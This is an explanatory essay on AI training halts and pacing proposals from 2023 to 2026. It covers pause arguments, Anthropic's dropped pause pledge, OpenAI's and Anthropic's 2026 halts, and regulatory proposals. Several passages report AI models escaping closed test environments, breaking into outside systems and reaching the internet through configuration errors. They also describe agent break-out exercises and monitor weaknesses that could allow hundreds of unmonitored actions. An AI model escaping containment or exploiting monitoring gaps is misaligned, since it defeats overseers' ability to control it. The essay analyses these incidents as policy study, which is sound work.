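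Even if both steps are sound, the argument does not establish a duty to halt. A duty to regulate lets each state choose reasonable means, so a state that required independent testing, strong security and official approval of large runs could claim to have fulfilled it. Anyone who disagreed would have to show that these measures were inadequate and that a halt would work better, and the principle cannot settle that factual dispute. The argument also treats any probability of extinction above zero as enough to trigger the duty. By that standard the MIRI treaty might also be unlawful, because attacks on data centres in nuclear-armed countries carry some risk of catastrophe. Supporters of a halt can best use the duty to answer governments that plan to do nothing.

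### A pause with no expiry date

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher (not MIRI's Peter Barnett), argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), an essay for a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, that a pause without an expiry date could last for decades. He observed that most past moratoria on technology either were lifted quickly or became lasting bans. Those on recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research were lifted quickly. Those on human cloning became lasting bans, as did the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests, which a treaty made permanent in 1963.

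Barnett thought a general campaign for a pause could make the second outcome more likely for AI. As chips and algorithms improved, governments would need increasing control over computing to keep the pause effective, and eventually something close to a world authority with wide surveillance powers, which could itself be dangerous. Meanwhile, people would go without the medicines and wealth that advanced AI might bring. He concluded that an indefinite pause would probably do more harm than good and would be substantially worse than a brief one.

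One reply is that he should have worried about a halt ending too early rather than lasting too long. AI is worth far more money than human cloning, and a government that resumed training secretly might gain a military advantage. The MIRI researchers hope that their treaty would last as long as necessary but fear that it would collapse too soon, for instance because of a secret state project. This reply is persuasive for a weak agreement but less so for a strong one, because the inspections and threats that would prevent an early collapse would also make the halt easier to prolong.

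Other supporters accept that a pause might last decades and think it would be worth it, which is reasonable for anyone who gives great weight to future generations. Barnett's argument is strongest against a pause that makes no provision for research.

An expiry date would meet his objection but could end the halt too early. If the MIRI treaty lapsed after ten years unless both the United States and China renewed it, either government could end the halt by refusing, even if alignment researchers had achieved nothing. Under the existing draft, either can prolong the halt by refusing to amend the treaty, even if the researchers have succeeded. Because both governments must agree, whoever drafts the treaty has to decide in advance whether ending the halt too early or too late would be worse. A longer renewal period or a third voting member would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

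### Safe in general or safe in this case

Participants in the forum debate also disagreed about what developers would have to prove. Some understood a pause "until AI is safe" to mean that nobody could train a frontier model until scientists had shown that advanced AI in general was safe. Others thought each developer should have to show only that its own system was safe.

Whether a halt is a blanket ban depends on whether the condition for resuming training is general or individual. Under a general condition, a company with a very careful design has to wait along with everyone else, and its evidence only contributes to the eventual consensus. Under an individual condition, the same company may proceed while its careless rivals may not. Drug law uses an individual condition, since a manufacturer isn't expected to vouch for other companies' drugs.

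The general condition is also much harder to meet. If twenty developers each have an independent 95% chance of satisfying a safety standard, the chance that all twenty do is only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

Supporters of the general condition can answer that AI differs from pills. If one company trained a safe but very capable model, others could learn from its methods and build unsafe versions, or thieves could copy the model and remove its safeguards. An official who judged only the first company's system would miss these risks. But regulators could address part of the problem by including security and secrecy in the individual test.

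Before a training run, a developer can offer only evidence about smaller models and about how its methods behave as models grow. That evidence is mostly general knowledge about AI, so the two standards are closer before training than they look. They differ more if the regulator lets developers scale up in steps. A developer that had tested one model thoroughly could then ask to train another three times as large, and its record would count in its favour. A company that had hidden bad test results would have a worse record, even if it used the same methods.

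PauseAI's wording suggests an individual test but also sets a condition on the whole field. A developer could train a powerful system if it could guarantee that the system was safe, but PauseAI says such a guarantee requires scientific consensus that the alignment problem has been solved. The MIRI draft uses individual approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Above that, the head of the technical body could exempt activities judged to be safe, such as medical technology, self-driving cars and safety evaluations, unless the United States or China objected. The draft is therefore not a blanket ban on all large runs. But the exemption would do little for the developer of a general-purpose model, because the first article forbids activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence, and a better general model would usually do that.

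### The six questions and the MIRI draft

| Question | Answer in the draft | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Warnings that superintelligence could cause human extinction | Whether models just above 10²⁴ FLOP add to that danger |
| Scope | Training above the limits, and research that would make general AI more capable or defeat inspection | How to tell in advance which ideas the research limits cover |
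| Exit condition | None in the articles, several possibilities in the discussion | Who must decide, and when |
| Burden of proof | On developers; officials assume that unauthorised training over the limits aims at superintelligence | How much evidence would be enough |
| Search for evidence | Tests of newly trained models, and research on monitoring chips | Who would do and fund alignment research |
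| Lesser measure | Adoption in stages, and exemptions for particular uses | Whether the early stages would be enough |

The trigger is precautionary, unlike Yudkowsky's. The MIRI researchers think catastrophe is likely, but they argue that the treaty would be justified even if the chance of extinction were only 10%. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of the AI researchers who responded gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and add that nuclear power regulators take strict measures against far smaller risks. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because Steel's consistency test also applies to the treaty. Supporters have to show that the risks of a war over enforcement and of governments abusing their control of chips and researchers are well below the danger that justifies the halt. The MIRI researchers discuss both risks and judge them smaller than those of an unrestricted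 race, but they don't estimate either one.

Barnett and Scher also recommend a less restrictive measure than a halt, an "Off Switch", meaning the legal and technical means to stop AI development worldwide. They say that even people who see no need for a halt should want this capability. Governments could register large chip clusters, test inspection methods and agree on who would give the order to halt, while developers continued training. This would preserve the option of a halt and be much less disruptive than imposing one.

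The MIRI researchers want a halt as well as the Off Switch because nobody can tell which training run will produce the first catastrophically dangerous model, so an order to stop might come too late. A government that accepted only the Off Switch would have to say which warning sign would make it act, and trust that the sign would appear before the dangerous model.

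## Training halts by AI companies, 2023 to 2026

AI companies can stop their own training without a law or a treaty. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each halted part of their training more than once, for periods from eleven days to at least six weeks. Because the companies set the terms themselves, the greater risk was that a halt would end too early rather than never end.

### A scheme for stopping together

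The 2023 letter asked every developer to stop training immediately, regardless of what its next model could do. Six months later, *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposed a halt that would begin only when a test found something dangerous.

Suppose a company finds in a test that its new model can break into well-defended computer systems. Under the scheme, the company stops training and releasing that model and similar ones. It restricts access to similar models already on sale and holds back research that would help others copy the capability. It then notifies other developers directly, through a public announcement, or through a third party such as a shared auditor, and they also stop work on similar models. During the halt, the first company isolates the model, guards it against theft, works out why it failed the test and tries to make it safer. Developers resume only when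 they have met a safety threshold.

Unlike the 2023 letter, this scheme ties the start and end of a halt to the same danger. But Alaga and Schuett do not specify how badly a model must do to fail or which other models count as similar. They want the threshold for failure to be high because a halt is so intrusive, but not so high that a dangerous model passes. A false alarm would needlessly stop every developer. If five developers each tested three models a year, and each test had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one needless halt in a year would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%.

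Alaga and Schuett cite a survey in which 93% of 51 experts agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Disagreeing would be odd, because each expert could imagine a different threshold for "sufficiently dangerous".

The main legal obstacle they name is antitrust law. In the United States, rivals may not make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If several developers agree to stop training, their customers wait longer for better models, much as they would if the companies had agreed to limit output. Good motives may not protect the companies. A society of engineers barred its members from competing on price, and argued that such competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978.

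Developers' legal risk depends on how they coordinate. If each one decides alone after reading a public announcement, a court has no agreement to strike down, but there is also no assurance that anyone will stop. A contract among developers offers more assurance but carries more legal risk. Alaga and Schuett suggest that a third party could ease some of the antitrust concerns, though it probably would not remove them if the developers had promised one another to obey it. A law requiring developers to pause would largely solve the antitrust problem, because they would be obeying the government rather than each other.

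### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company promised to test its models for dangerous capabilities and to pause training or delay release if its safeguards fell behind those capabilities. Other leading developers then published similar policies, all of them voluntary.

A company can rewrite its own voluntary commitments. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes an early example. The 2023 policy assigned models to numbered safety levels, and Anthropic promised to define level 4, including the tests that would give warning of it, before training a level 3 model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 protections in May 2025, its policy had general thresholds for level 4 but not the detailed warning tests. A spokesperson told Obsolete that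 the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision.

That revision also replaced some numerical thresholds with more qualitative ones. SaferAI, which grades AI companies' risk management, responded within a week by lowering Anthropic's rating from "moderate" to "weak", according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on Anthropic's policies and finances.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed the pledge to pause because of competition. It replaced the pledge with regular risk reports, outside expert review in certain cases, and a set of safety goals that it calls ambitious but nonbinding. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. An Anthropic risk report from early 2026 has a section on the benefits of Anthropic operating as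 a frontier company, and separate sections on what the whole industry should do.

The reasoning matches the earlier calculation, in which a developer that stops alone gives up its gain without removing the danger. But Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, and its founders hoped that other companies would copy its responsible practices. If a company drops a pledge once the pledge puts it at a disadvantage, others have little to copy. Anthropic could answer that a company far behind its rivals also has little influence.

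*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* suggests a less flattering, financial motive. Anthropic weakened its policy in steps, each at a higher valuation, and raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion in the month it dropped the pledge. The timing is weak evidence, because the valuation rose throughout the period and would have been higher at each change whatever the motive.

OpenAI has also pledged to respond appropriately when proceeding would pose an "unacceptable safety risk". Its response may include slowing or stopping the development of systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard. The pledge lets OpenAI judge which risks are unacceptable, so outsiders cannot tell in advance which test result would stop a training run.

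### OpenAI's halts in August and September

Several companies disclosed in 2026 that their AI models had escaped closed test environments and broken into other organisations' computers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the company's first halts. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training, in which a model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts it according to the results. The company was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It gave two triggers: a break-in by its agents in July, and preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might be capable of cyberattacks at the level the company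 calls critical. The second trigger is close to the failed test in Alaga and Schuett's scheme.

Fortune's headline, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), suggests a broader halt than the article describes, since smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. OpenAI stressed in *Pacing our model development* that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products."

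Engineers used the two weeks to strengthen the closed environments and extend model monitoring. Before starting the largest run, OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller ones, but it did not say how much would be enough. Its later account, *Path to Astra* (2026), dates the start to 28 August, ten days after the announcement.

OpenAI's announcement also contains a rule for much shorter halts. Automatic detectors examine a model's activity during training and alert staff if they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. This rule is more precisely precautionary than the two-week halt because it has a clear trigger and a deadline, and it puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation needed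 to run the models it covers.

In September, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of the models on 1 October. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, but Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) gives 20 September, which fits the 11-day pause.

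During the halt, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its strengthened environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the company's own settings, which let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and blocked internet access for frontier training before resuming it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the exercise exposed a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites depend on.

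OpenAI rightly allowed the experiments needed to end its halt. It had to run capable agents to learn whether they would escape, so it ran some for that purpose while it kept ordinary training suspended. In the earlier calculation, q was high, but only for a narrow question. The company learned a good deal about whether its environments could contain the agents, and probably much less about why its models tried to escape.

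The result was also only partly reassuring. In the statement quoted by The Tribune, OpenAI said it had found no easy way onto the internet that its monitors would miss, but it did not rule out harder ones. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year. One of these could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that neither organisation had verified this.

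The order of events supports the worry about ending a halt too early. In August, OpenAI listed better isolation from the internet among the safeguards it was introducing. It started its largest run at the end of that month, and within about three weeks a model had reached the internet again. OpenAI says it contained the incident, and a longer halt in August might not have prevented it, since someone can misconfigure a system at any time. Still, the company had judged its safeguards good enough to proceed, and then had to stop a wider range of work than before.

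### Anthropic's halts

Anthropic's first halt of 2026 was narrower. After its models entered outside systems during tests, the company suspended certain cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. Its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks. In Fortune (2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called such temporary changes a good first step but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

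Anthropic later postponed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying on 30 November that the company wanted to "improve the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment." Weights are a model's parameters, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

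Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic raised the standards it must meet before training its next generation of models and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Anthropic also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei would postpone the training run further if necessary. The delay therefore ends when Anthropic meets its own standard, and January is only an expected date.

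Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, nor any credible concern that one had occurred. The delay still had a trigger under the precautionary principle, which requires a plausible threat. Theft of a more capable model's weights is plausible even if nobody has tried it. But without a specific finding, others cannot easily judge whether six weeks is too long or too short.

Anthropic also held back the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Withholding a model protects the public from misuse by customers, but it does not reduce the risk that the model is stolen or escapes during training.

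### Amodei on pausing

Amodei (2026) announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. The lawyers Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) suggest that his first call to slow down, on 12 September, began a new phase in the debate.

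Amodei's two positions are consistent if "AI development" means the whole activity. Anthropic continued its research, kept selling models, and released new versions of two of them on 9 November. It paused only the pretraining of one model, and thereby paced its development as a whole. Newspapers that wrote that the company had halted training were describing this pause, but their wording suggested a much broader halt.

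Amodei's reasons are harder to limit to large pauses. If a lead over authoritarian states is a reason not to pause, then any delay to the leading American model reduces that lead. Mathur reports that Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at 6 to 12 months, so six weeks is about 12% to 23% of it. Amodei evidently considers that loss acceptable in exchange for better safeguards. His disagreement with supporters of a pause is therefore partly about how long and broad it should be, and how much safety each extra month would bring.

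Amodei also writes in the essay that "we would stop" if the company ever came to believe that it was not possible to build AI safely. This nearly restores the pledge that Anthropic had removed nine months earlier, but it is weaker. It depends on a broad judgment about whether safe AI is possible, rather than on whether particular safeguards are ready, and Amodei names no finding that would lead the company to conclude that it is not.

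Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, describes a full pause on AI development. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that thinks many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small. The group wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Resuming would therefore depend partly on what the Chinese government does, whereas Anthropic can end its delay by improving its own security and alignment.

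### How much time six weeks buys

Amodei calls a six-week delay to Anthropic's pretraining "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the same delay sets back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

These claims can both be true, because one is about a company's position in a race and the other is about when the danger arrives. The gap between 42 days and three is large, but Anthropic did not stop its other research. While the run waits, researchers can use the chips for other work and try new methods on smaller models, so the run may start from a better design.

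Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the delay. The figure is a median, and he describes the group's related estimates as highly uncertain. The method is open to question because nobody has observed the full automation of AI research, which these models are meant to predict. An analyst who believed that each new pretraining run brings large, sudden gains would expect a longer delay.

More importantly, the estimate measures when dangerous capabilities arrive, not how prepared anyone will be. The six-week delay is worthwhile if it prevents the theft of a dangerous model, even if the capabilities arrive on the same day. It achieved little if Anthropic would have done the same security work during pretraining. Reassigning staff may matter more than the delay itself. A hundred people contribute about 12 person-years of work in six weeks but 100 in a year, and the company could have reassigned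 them without delaying the run.

### What outsiders can verify

Tech Trenches, a technology blog, complains that nobody outside Anthropic can check that the delay happened. Outsiders did not see the original November date and will not see pretraining begin, and the company alone decides when its safeguards are ready.

Anthropic's share prospectus partly answers the complaint. The company filed it on 26 October, five weeks before Amodei's essay, and reported in it that pretraining of a new base model had been delayed by over a month. Investors can sue over a false statement in a prospectus, so Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did postpone something. The disclosure also makes it unlikely that Amodei invented the delay for his essay.

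The prospectus does not confirm the rest of his account. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the prospectus described the purpose of the delay as protecting weights and intellectual property from theft, which a company would also want for commercial reasons. Reports of the filing do not mention alignment, the other purpose given in the essay. They also give neither the November nor the January date, so it is a reasonable inference, but still an inference, that both documents describe the same delay.

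The filing also gives some evidence about the company's motives. It includes a warning, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), that safety measures may slow capability gains compared with competitors and affect revenue. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi concluded from the filing that, apart from accepting outside evaluators, Anthropic would not pace itself unless the whole industry did. The delay is an exception, though perhaps too small to change that conclusion much. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but a stock index was adding the company that day, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay.

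Outside evaluators could provide better evidence of the delay than a prospectus. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and Amodei says the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have roughly the same access as employees. METR's stay ended before the month in which the run was originally due to start, so it might have seen the plan but could not have observed whether the company kept to the delay. An evaluator who stayed through January could compare the schedule with how the chips were used and publish the findings. But Anthropic would have to allow publication, and according to Tech Trenches, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its report on the pace of AI progress.

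### The six questions

| Question | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic's environments | Anthropic's pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A break-in, and signs of critical cyber capability | A model's access to the internet | Models' access to outside systems | Higher standards for the next generation |
| Scope | Some reinforcement learning, and the largest planned run | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Higher-risk practice environments | Pretraining of the next frontier model |
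| Exit condition | Stronger safeguards and more evidence of alignment | Tested and repaired defences | No public standard | The company's own standard, expected in January |
| Burden of proof | On the company, which also judges | The same | The same | The same |
| Search for evidence | Smaller runs and security tests | Attempted escapes by AI agents | A review of past tests | Security and alignment work |
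| Lesser measure | Other work continued | Not discussed publicly | The pause was itself narrow | Other research continued |

These halts compare well with the others in their search for evidence. OpenAI had money, staff and a strong wish to resume, so in eleven days it did the kind of work that the 2023 letter had assigned to nobody in particular. That wish also makes it hard to trust that the burden of proof has been met, because the developer both supplies the evidence and decides whether it is sufficient. In the November essay, as quoted by Tech Trenches, Amodei himself says that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution."

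None of the halts was close to a ban. Most work continued, and OpenAI's halt ended within weeks. Because the halts were narrow, they are also hard to distinguish from lesser measures. For example, pausing a few risky training environments is much like suspending part of a project to fix a problem.

Unilateral halts avoid the antitrust problem, but they leave rivals free to continue. OpenAI's September halt began around the 20th, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on the 22nd. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, Anthropic would have had to respond to a failed test at OpenAI by checking whether its own model was similar and holding it back if it was.

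## Proposed laws that make training conditional on safeguards

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Their main request, quoted in Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, was that the government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the means to slow development rather than a slowdown itself, so their request resembles the Off Switch that Barnett and Scher recommend.

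Automated AI development is the use of AI models to do the research that improves AI. In its extreme form, full recursive self-improvement, a model builds its successor without human involvement and the successor does the same. Fist and Khan, of the think tank Institute for Progress, interpret the letter as claiming that the companies are close to automating their research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that an option to slow down would be a good protection. In a second article, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they and their colleagues find empirical support for rapid progress towards automation. They think it is less clear how much automation would speed up AI development or whether it would be severely dangerous.

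Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for an actual slowdown in September. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), he was convinced because AI was beginning to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had carried out the July break-in. He estimated that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents with the same faults could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

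Amodei's essay proposed three steps. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators, then democratic governments and companies would agree on a pace, and finally democracies would negotiate with authoritarian states. The second step would need an exemption from antitrust law. The third might include a speed limit on self-improvement, which Amodei compared to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles and described as at the very edge of what is possible. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

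In November, Amodei, OpenAI and an expert panel in California each published more specific proposals. These would all let frontier training continue on certain conditions, so they are alternatives to a halt, though some could also work as bans.

### Power to block a training run

Amodei had suggested a government veto in June, when he was mainly concerned with finished models. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), under that version independent auditors would investigate any model trained with more than a set amount of computation before its public launch, and governments could block its release if the auditors found an unacceptable risk.

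Amodei's November outline moves the checks earlier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises its five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would also examine the models, and embedded evaluators would check the company's safety practices from inside. The fourth principle is a waiting period before a new model may help build the next one. The fifth, which Amodei calls pacing the frontier, is a power to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

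The government would therefore have two grounds for blocking a training run. It could act against an unacceptable risk to the public under the second principle, or under the fifth if a model had become more capable and its safeguards had not kept up. The fifth principle resembles the 1976 rules on recombinant DNA, which required more secure laboratories for more dangerous experiments. Those rules defined four levels of containment, whereas Amodei proposes no thresholds and leaves them to a qualified agency.

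If developers need an agency's permission for a training run, the agency can stop the run by doing nothing, as happened with new GM crops in Europe. If the agency only has the power to block runs, they go ahead unless it acts. Amodei's wording suggests a power to block, so a slow or understaffed agency would be more likely to let a dangerous run go ahead than to create an undeclared moratorium.

Amodei also wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, supports the blocking power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgments, because the science of risk assessment is still too weak. He would rather accept those judgments than leave the decision to companies that profit from going ahead.

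In his commentary on the essay, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he does not know how to specify a risk report that an unwilling company would find hard to game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California law and kept another as its own policy. An official who relied only on such reports might approve a dangerous run because the paperwork was good, so the power to block runs depends on the testers and evaluators in the other principles.

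### Waiting before a model helps build the next one

The fourth principle would bar the use of a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially, and safety work would be exempt. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it would keep the cycle of automated improvement from accelerating out of control and give people time to study each model. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version on its own models.

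The company could still train its next model during the wait. Its researchers could work by hand or with older models, and it could sell the new model to customers unless another rule prevented it. Even if the agency extended the wait forever, it would prohibit only research with the newest models, so the waiting period is the least likely of the November proposals to become a ban on training.

Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the rule's wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. It would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months, probably because the wait would apply to more models before that later milestone. A 14-day wait throughout the same period would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively.

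These estimates are highly uncertain, and they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's rule would apply only to significant increases in capability, so a company could try to avoid it by making many small ones. If a 5% improvement did not count as significant, ten in a row would make a model 63% better (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63) without any wait. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that had completed its wait, instead of with its immediate predecessor.

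Someone would also have to check that the company obeyed. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its own systems, so keeping a new version out of research would mean controlling which version thousands of routine tasks use. Embedded evaluators could inspect the records of those tasks, which is another reason to treat the five principles as a package.

### Caps on computing for research

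Amodei prefers his thresholds to a cap on the computing power used for research, but the AI Futures Project prefers the cap. The cap would limit how many chips a company could use for experiments and training, and the company could use the rest to serve customers. The compute thresholds in earlier proposals limit each training run separately, so a company could stay below them and still run thousands of small experiments, all of which would count toward the cap.

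Caps would have more effect as research became automated. A company with human researchers needs chips for their experiments. If AI models replace the researchers, the company also needs chips to run the models, so a single cap would limit both the experiments it can run and the number of AI researchers it can use.

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project begin their case for caps by objecting to the use of safety cases. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They think making progress depend on safety cases is the wrong way to pace AI at present, and Lifland's comment about contested judgments helps explain why. Officials would have to decide whether an argument about an unfamiliar system was convincing while the company pressed them to say yes. With a cap, they would mainly have to count chips and check what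 the chips were doing, which is not trivial but doesn't require anyone to understand a new model.

A safety-case requirement lets a company with better safeguards proceed sooner, whereas a cap on computing slows careful and careless companies equally. The cap also wouldn't rise automatically with evidence of safety. A cap that left companies a tenth of their research computing would still allow training, but one set near zero would halt it without any condition for resuming.

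Moderate caps may also slow progress less than they seem to. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step up in capability takes several times as much computation as the last. If a company must quadruple its computation every year to keep up its progress, losing half its chips puts it only about six months behind. It would fall further behind if its stock of chips also stopped growing. The effect is uncertain because researchers with fewer chips might find better methods more slowly, or might waste fewer experiments.

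Fist and his colleagues suggest a milder version. The government would define thresholds at which automated research becomes severely risky. A company that crossed one would get incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to wider use of existing AI. No company would have to stop, but one that expected a large enough advantage from the risky research might refuse the incentives.

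### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI published its proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, set out two principles. The first is that there should be limits, which can change over time, on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

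OpenAI wants to define the thresholds using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text. Suppose a model assigns the actual next word a probability of 1/2 in one sentence and 1/8 in another. Its perplexity is √(2 × 8) = 4, so on average its predictions are as uncertain as a guess among four equally likely words. A better model that assigned both words a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect model would have a perplexity of 1.

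Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of this number, which is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives approximate log-perplexities for several of its models. The second column converts them, assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Capabilities, according to Pachocki |
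|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics (a later model) |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further transformative capabilities, as yet unknown |

Small changes in the score have come with large changes in ability, but nobody could tell in advance which ability would appear at which score. Pachocki therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before crossing it. OpenAI thinks the condition for crossing it should concern monitorability, or how reliably people can observe what a model is doing. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes as it works.

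Better algorithms weaken a limit on computation, but they also lower perplexity and so bring the developer closer to a perplexity limit. Perplexity also falls gradually during pretraining, so engineers can watch it and stop before the model crosses the limit, whereas with most tests of dangerous capabilities they can find out only afterwards.

The main disadvantage, which Pachocki acknowledges, is that perplexity does not measure progress made outside pretraining. Teaching a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's published scores differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score might have allowed nearly all the progress of those years.

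Scores are also hard to compare between companies, because each uses its own test text and divides text into tokens differently. A company could stay within a limit by choosing test text that its model predicts badly. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. A regulator would need a secret test text that no company had trained on.

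InfoCom adds that OpenAI does not say how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments might play. Altman, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), calls the proposal "a high-level idea" and says the details will matter a lot.

OpenAI's first principle is closer to a prohibition than its second. A developer can cross a monitoring threshold by building a better monitor, but the limit on how far AI may surpass people would apply even to a perfectly aligned system. OpenAI's reason for the limit is still precautionary, since it fears people could not control something so far beyond their understanding. It says the limit could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. If they did not improve enough, the limit would permanently ban any system above it. OpenAI accepts this, saying it would rather never build superintelligence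 than surrender human control.

### Emergency stop orders in California

Governor Newsom vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). He asked for new recommendations after the break-ins of 2026. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, was published on 16 November, and its recommendations would give state officials the power to stop a model themselves.

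According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model to issue an emergency order. The order would take effect at once, but a court would review it, and the developer could ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and rescind the order once the imminent danger passed. California's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what happened and update its safety guidance.

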